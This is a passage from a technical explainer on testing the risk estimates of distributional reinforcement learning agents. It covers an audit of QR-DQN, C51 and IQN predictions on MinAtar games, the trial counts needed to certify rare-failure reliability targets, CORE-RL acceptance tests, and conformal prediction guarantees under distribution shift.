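W is the Wasserstein distance between the two return distributions, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their means. If one action is at least as good at every quantile, the two terms are equal and Δ is 0. Any risk measure that ranks higher returns as better, including CVaR, then gives the same choice of action as the mean. If each action is better at some quantiles, Δ is positive.

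For Bista's drone, the three lowest returns from moving are 18, 3 and 1 below those from hovering, and the other five are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 above. The average absolute gap is 48/8 = 6 and the means differ by 0.5, so Δ is 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. Dueling GAN-DDQN would always predict a Δ of 0, because its actions' distributions differ only by a shift.

The audit of each agent has four steps:

1. Run the trained agent and collect 2,000 different states.
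2. Rank the states by predicted Δ and select 49 of them, including 14 from the top 2%.
3. For each of the two actions, restart the game 2,000 times from saved copies of the state, force that action, and then let the agent play on.
4. Calculate the actual Δ from the returns and compare it with the prediction.

Prasad counts a prediction as refuted if it is too high to be consistent with the sampled returns at 95% confidence. A trade-off counts as confirmed if the actual Δ is larger than the differences that arise by chance between two halves of a single action's returns. Many predictions are neither refuted nor confirmed.

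### False alarms in three small games

Prasad trained 33 agents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The table shows the share of predictions refuted in the top 2% of states for each game, then the range across games for lower-ranked states.

| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix | Lower-ranked states | Trade-offs confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% | 5–20% | 0 of 735 |
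| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% | 5–16% | 0 of 441 |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% | 7–8% | 0 of 441 |

The correlation between predicted and actual gaps was between −0.11 and 0.08 in every game. The most striking errors came from Breakout states where the ball was already lost. All 2,000 restarts gave the same return, yet QR-DQN predicted gaps of up to 0.44. These states made up 14 of QR-DQN's 70 top-ranked Breakout states.

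The refutation rates are high partly because the largest errors end up at the top of the ranking, while small predictions are almost impossible to refute. When Prasad shuffled QR-DQN's predictions among the audited states, 81% of the top ones were refuted on average, compared with 79% before shuffling. The agents therefore placed their strongest predictions no better than chance.

The confirmation test found no trade-offs, which is mainly evidence about the games. The test uses only actual returns and could typically detect gaps above about 0.07, so these games probably contain few real trade-offs that large under the agents' policies. With so little variation to predict, even a good agent might show almost no correlation. The audit is strong evidence that the agents raise false alarms, but it can't show how often they would miss a real danger.

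The false risks seem to come from training. In Breakout, the refutation rate was already 81% after 500,000 steps and was 83% after three million, although the average score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Agents trained on the same game from different random starting points also disagreed. For a typical top-ranked state, the other agents predicted a gap only about 4% as large as the first agent's.

Prasad also audited one pretrained QR-DQN agent for each of two full-size Atari games. The audit refuted all 14 top predictions in Breakout but only two in Seaquest, because most of the predicted gaps in Seaquest were too small to test. Both agents had trained without the random action repeats used in the audit, so Prasad does not treat these results as an independent replication.

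An accurate mean does not guarantee an accurate distribution. In a simple chain task in *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026), the return distribution learned with one training objective could collapse and be badly wrong, while its mean stayed close to the means learned with objectives that fitted the distribution well.

### Choosing the safer action

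An inaccurate distribution might still rank actions correctly. Prasad tested this in top-ranked states where the two actions clearly differed in their actual CVaR at 10%. The table shows how often ranking the actions by the agent's predicted CVaR, or by its predicted mean, identified the safer one.

| Agent and game | States | Chosen by CVaR | Chosen by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% |
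| QR-DQN, Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% |
| QR-DQN, Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% |
| C51, Breakout | 17 | 65% | 71% |
| C51, Seaquest | 18 | 28% | 56% |
| C51, Asterix | 14 | 36% | 57% |

In Breakout, QR-DQN made much better choices using CVaR than using the mean. In Seaquest, its CVaR choices were right less than half the time, and the average loss in CVaR was about twice as large as when the agent ignored risk. Using CVaR also helped IQN in Breakout, but in Asterix IQN picked the safer action 47% of the time using CVaR, compared with 73% using the mean. Prasad found no rule for predicting when to trust CVaR choices.

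These samples are small, and the Seaquest result for QR-DQN is only just statistically significant at this risk level, though it is stronger for CVaR at 25%. Since the audit confirmed no trade-offs, the safer action in many of these states probably also had the higher true mean. Some of the wrong choices may therefore come from errors in the predicted means rather than in the tails.

### Tasks with a known answer

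To check that the audit could detect real risk, Prasad built RiskyGrid, a corridor of ten steps. At each step, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a fair coin flip that pays 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g. Both choices have the same mean, and for a single step the excess gap is exactly g. The agent can see the value of g for every step.

The audit confirmed a trade-off in 143 of 147 states, and the other four had g = 0. QR-DQN's predictions correlated with the actual gaps at 0.92, and its CVaR choices were almost always right. With much smaller gambles, from 0.05 to 0.4, the audit still confirmed 96 to 100% of the trade-offs at each size, and the correlation was 0.89.

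This rules out the simplest objection to the audit, that its tests were too weak to confirm anything. It also shows that QR-DQN can learn real risks when they are visible and immediate. But the bad outcome in RiskyGrid happens half the time, so the agent has many examples to learn from. The control is weak evidence about whether QR-DQN can learn a failure that affects one packet in 100,000.

### Repairs that did not work

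Prasad tried three ways to improve the predictions. The first, training QR-DQN to maximise CVaR at 25%, didn't help. The audit refuted 88 to 98% of the top predictions and confirmed no trade-offs.

The second was to average the quantiles of five networks. Since separately trained agents make different errors, averaging should cancel some of them. The refutation rate fell from 95% to 57% in Asterix and from 95% to 81% in Breakout, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. The audit also confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout, though the correlation between predicted and actual gaps stayed low in all three games.

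The third repair, recalibration, used actual gaps from some states to rescale the predictions for others. It worked on the control tasks, but on MinAtar it reduced refutations only by shrinking the top predictions to between 12 and 22% of their original size, after which they no longer indicated any trade-off. Prasad concludes that the agents' predictions contain no useful information about risk, so rescaling cannot fix them. This may be too strong, because if the games contain almost no trade-offs, predicting almost none is correct. Recalibration is hard to use in practice because an engineer needs thousands of restarts to find the right scale, and the scale for one task may be wrong for another.

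### Two mistakes that produced wrong audits

Prasad concluded from the first audit that all the predicted risk was false. But copying a saved game had also copied its random number generator, so every restart replayed the same future. The same mistake would have hidden the risk in any game. Prasad noticed it because a game with random events appeared completely predictable. The final version of the audit gives each restart a new random seed.

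The second audit made the opposite error and confirmed two thirds of the predictions. It used only 200 restarts per action and counted any gap above 0.05 as real. But even two samples from the same distribution differ by chance. In one Breakout state with highly variable returns, the chance gap with 200 restarts averaged about 0.07 and exceeded about 0.22 in 5% of cases. The final audit uses 2,000 restarts and measures the chance gap separately for each state.

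### What the audit has not tested

Prasad did not audit any GAN-based agents or network controllers. An engineer could run the same test on GAN-DDQN by restarting its slicing simulator and comparing the actual returns with the generated ones. Prasad also leaves open whether agents designed for better calibration would perform better. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues, 2024) presents one such agent, built on QR-DQN.

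Even with a network simulator, this audit would be poorly suited to URLLC. A failure with a probability of 0.00001 has a 98% chance of never appearing in 2,000 restarts. As with the Wasserstein distance, such rare failures barely change the excess gap. A 50 ms stall with that probability changes the gap by at most 0.001 ms. To check the extreme tail, an engineer needs many more trials and a test that counts failures directly.

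### How many trials a reliability target needs

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that p is below 0.00001, n must be large enough that a system exactly at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time:

$$(1-0.00001)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99999} \approx 299{,}572$$

Dividing 3 by the target failure rate gives the approximate number of trials needed if none fail. Allowing one failure raises the number to about 474,000, and allowing two raises it to about 630,000.

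A system has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. With a true failure rate of one in a million, ten times better than required, it still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299,572 trials. (The 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ packets that She and colleagues estimate would contain about 1,000 losses at URLLC loss rates, enough to measure the rate rather than just put a limit on it.)

At 1,000 packets a second, 300,000 packets take only five minutes to send, but they are not 300,000 independent trials if delays cluster. If conditions on the link last for 0.1 seconds, each group of 100 packets may succeed or fail together, so the test contains only 3,000 independent trials. To get 300,000, the engineer would need about 30 million packets, or more than eight hours of traffic. If each trial is a one-minute drone flight, 300,000 trials take 208 days of flying.

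### CORE-RL

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of counting into an acceptance test for controllers from outside suppliers. In its motivating example, a telecom operator has to approve a radio controller without seeing its code or training. The tester only needs to send the controller observations and receive its actions, so the test works whether or not the controller learns a return distribution.

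An episode counts as a failure if the agent doesn't complete the task or exceeds its safety limit. Counting both prevents an agent from looking safe because it gives up early, or successful because it ignores the limit. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot failed its task in 1.5% of episodes but exceeded its safety limit in 99.8%.

After k failures in N episodes, the Clopper–Pearson method calculates an upper bound on the true failure rate, p_max, by solving

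$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{N}{j}\,p_{\max}^{\,j}\,(1-p_{\max})^{N-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the true rate is p_max. For 90% confidence in a single test, δ is 0.1. GS and colleagues use a smaller δ when they test several conditions, so the confidence level applies to all the bounds together. They ran 10,000 episodes per condition and required an upper bound of at most 5%. Two of the 12 combinations of agent and task passed under normal conditions. In both, the agent had been trained with an adjustable penalty on safety costs.

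Even a perfect record in this test would not show that a system meets a URLLC target. With zero failures in 10,000 episodes, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.0004, which is 40 times the target.

GS and colleagues also calculate a lower bound on the average reward with Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range of possible rewards, from a to b:

$$\mu \ge \hat{\mu} - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

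The bound on the true average reward is valid but of little use here. For one agent with a measured average of 21.7, it guarantees only that the true average is above −278. This gap of about 300 implies an assumed reward range of about 20,000.

For the delay tests, the researchers made a simulated car's actions take effect one, two or five steps late. The table compares an agent trained with the safety penalty with an ordinary PPO agent when no noise was added.

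| Delay | Safety-trained: failures | Upper bound | Result | PPO: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60% | 5.13% | Fail | 19.5% |
| 1 step | 4.12% | 4.62% | Pass | 18.2% |
| 2 steps | 4.14% | 4.64% | Pass | 15.8% |
| 5 steps | 4.20% | 4.70% | Pass | 12.4% |

The safety-trained agent passed with every delay and narrowly failed without one in these results, although GS and colleagues describe it in their main text as unreliable under delay. Its small improvement with delay could be chance, but its average reward fell from 23.4 to 18.6. These tests used fixed delays, so they don't show how either agent would cope with a link that is usually fast but occasionally stalls.

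The paper suggests saving time by adding episodes only while a pass still looks possible. But if an engineer checks the bound repeatedly and stops as soon as it passes, the chance of approving a bad controller is higher than stated. The engineer has to either fix the number of episodes in advance or account for the repeated checks in the calculation.

### Guaranteed ranges for predicted returns

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a prediction, based on how wrong similar predictions have been. Suppose an engineer has 99 test episodes that the model did not train on. The engineer calculates the error in each prediction and uses the 90th smallest error as the margin. The return of a new episode will then fall within that margin of its prediction at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is badly wrong, because larger errors produce a wider margin. But the new episode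 must be exchangeable with the test episodes, meaning that reordering the episodes would not change their joint probability.

For coverage of 1 − α with n test episodes, the margin is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. If α is 0.00001 and there are fewer than 99,999 episodes, this rank exceeds n, and the only guaranteed range is infinitely wide.

Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, apply the method to returns in tasks that never end, where nobody can observe a complete return. They add up the observed rewards for k steps and draw the rest from the learned return distribution:

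$$\tilde{G} = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}R_{k-1} + \gamma^k \tilde{Z}(S_k)$$

Z̃(S_k) is a random draw from the predicted return distribution for the state reached after k steps. The margin comes from the differences between these partly observed returns and the predicted means. Gan and colleagues sample steps at random from memory to reduce the dependence between neighbouring steps, and favour states similar to those where they will use the predictions.

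Because part of each return comes from the model, the model's errors weaken the guarantee. With unlimited test data, the coverage is at least

$$1 - \alpha - \epsilon_w - \sqrt{2L\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}[\bar W]}$$

Here ε_w is the error from reweighting the states, L is the highest density of the true return distribution, and W̄ is the largest Wasserstein error of the learned distribution in any state. For example, with L = 0.2, γ = 0.8, k = 5 and an average W̄ of 0.1, the last term is 0.11, so a nominal 90% range is guaranteed only 79% coverage. To keep that term below 0.00001, W̄ would have to be less than one billionth. Using more observed steps reduces the term, but it also widened the ranges in the paper's experiments.

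In two small simulated tasks, the method's corrected ranges contained close to 90% of returns over 50 repetitions, while ranges taken directly from the learned quantiles contained too few. This is good evidence that the correction works at the 90% level, including when the tested policy differs slightly from the one that produced the data, but the study did not test rare failures.

The ranges would also be hard to use for choosing actions. In the simple version that Gan and colleagues tested, the margin is nearly the same for every state, so it doesn't identify the dangerous ones. The guarantee holds only on average across states, so if 5% of states are dangerous, 90% ranges could miss the return in all of them and still meet it.

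### When conditions change

All these tests assume that the system will run under the conditions it was tested in. In the CORE-RL experiments, a safety-trained agent steering a simple robot towards a goal failed in 2.9% of episodes with accurate sensors. With random sensor errors scaled to 5% of each sensor's range, it failed in 39%. In a task with a car, slightly rearranging the surroundings raised the safety-trained agent's failure rate from 4.6% to 19%, and PPO's from 20% to 91%. Running more episodes under the original conditions would have tightened the bound on the failure rate for those conditions, but would not have revealed these increases.

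A theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) shows that if the probability of any event changes by at most ρ, the guaranteed coverage falls from 1 − α to 1 − α − ρ. A change of 0.001 lowers a 90% guarantee only to 89.9%, but it lowers a 99.999% guarantee to 99.899%, which allows 101 times as many failures.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) explains that robust conformal methods widen the range to cover every change up to a stated size. The engineer has to choose that size in advance. If a new kind of interference causes a larger change, the guarantee no longer applies.

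Changing the controller can also invalidate a guarantee, even if the network stays the same. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that an engineer who estimates the risk of several policies and picks the most ambitious one that looks safe tends to pick one whose risk was underestimated. Their method uses data from a policy known to be safe and, as in importance sampling, reweights each recorded failure by how much more or less often the new policy would take the same action. It then limits how far the new policy can depart from the safe one, using a calculation that accounts for this selection bias.

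The method keeps the average loss below a chosen limit, where the loss can be a yes-or-no measure of failure. Prinster and colleagues tested it on medical questions, choosing which data to collect, and molecule design, but not on networks or robots. The method corrects for changes in the agent's actions but assumes that the environment still responds to each action as it did before.

The controller itself can break that assumption. If it sends more traffic to the link it predicts will be fastest, that link may become congested. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies feedback in which acting on predictions changes the data. Its guarantee applies once retraining has brought the predictor close to a stable point, and it is weaker the further the predictor is from that point. The engineer therefore has to collect the test packets after the new controller has changed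 the traffic, and repeat the test if the traffic keeps changing.
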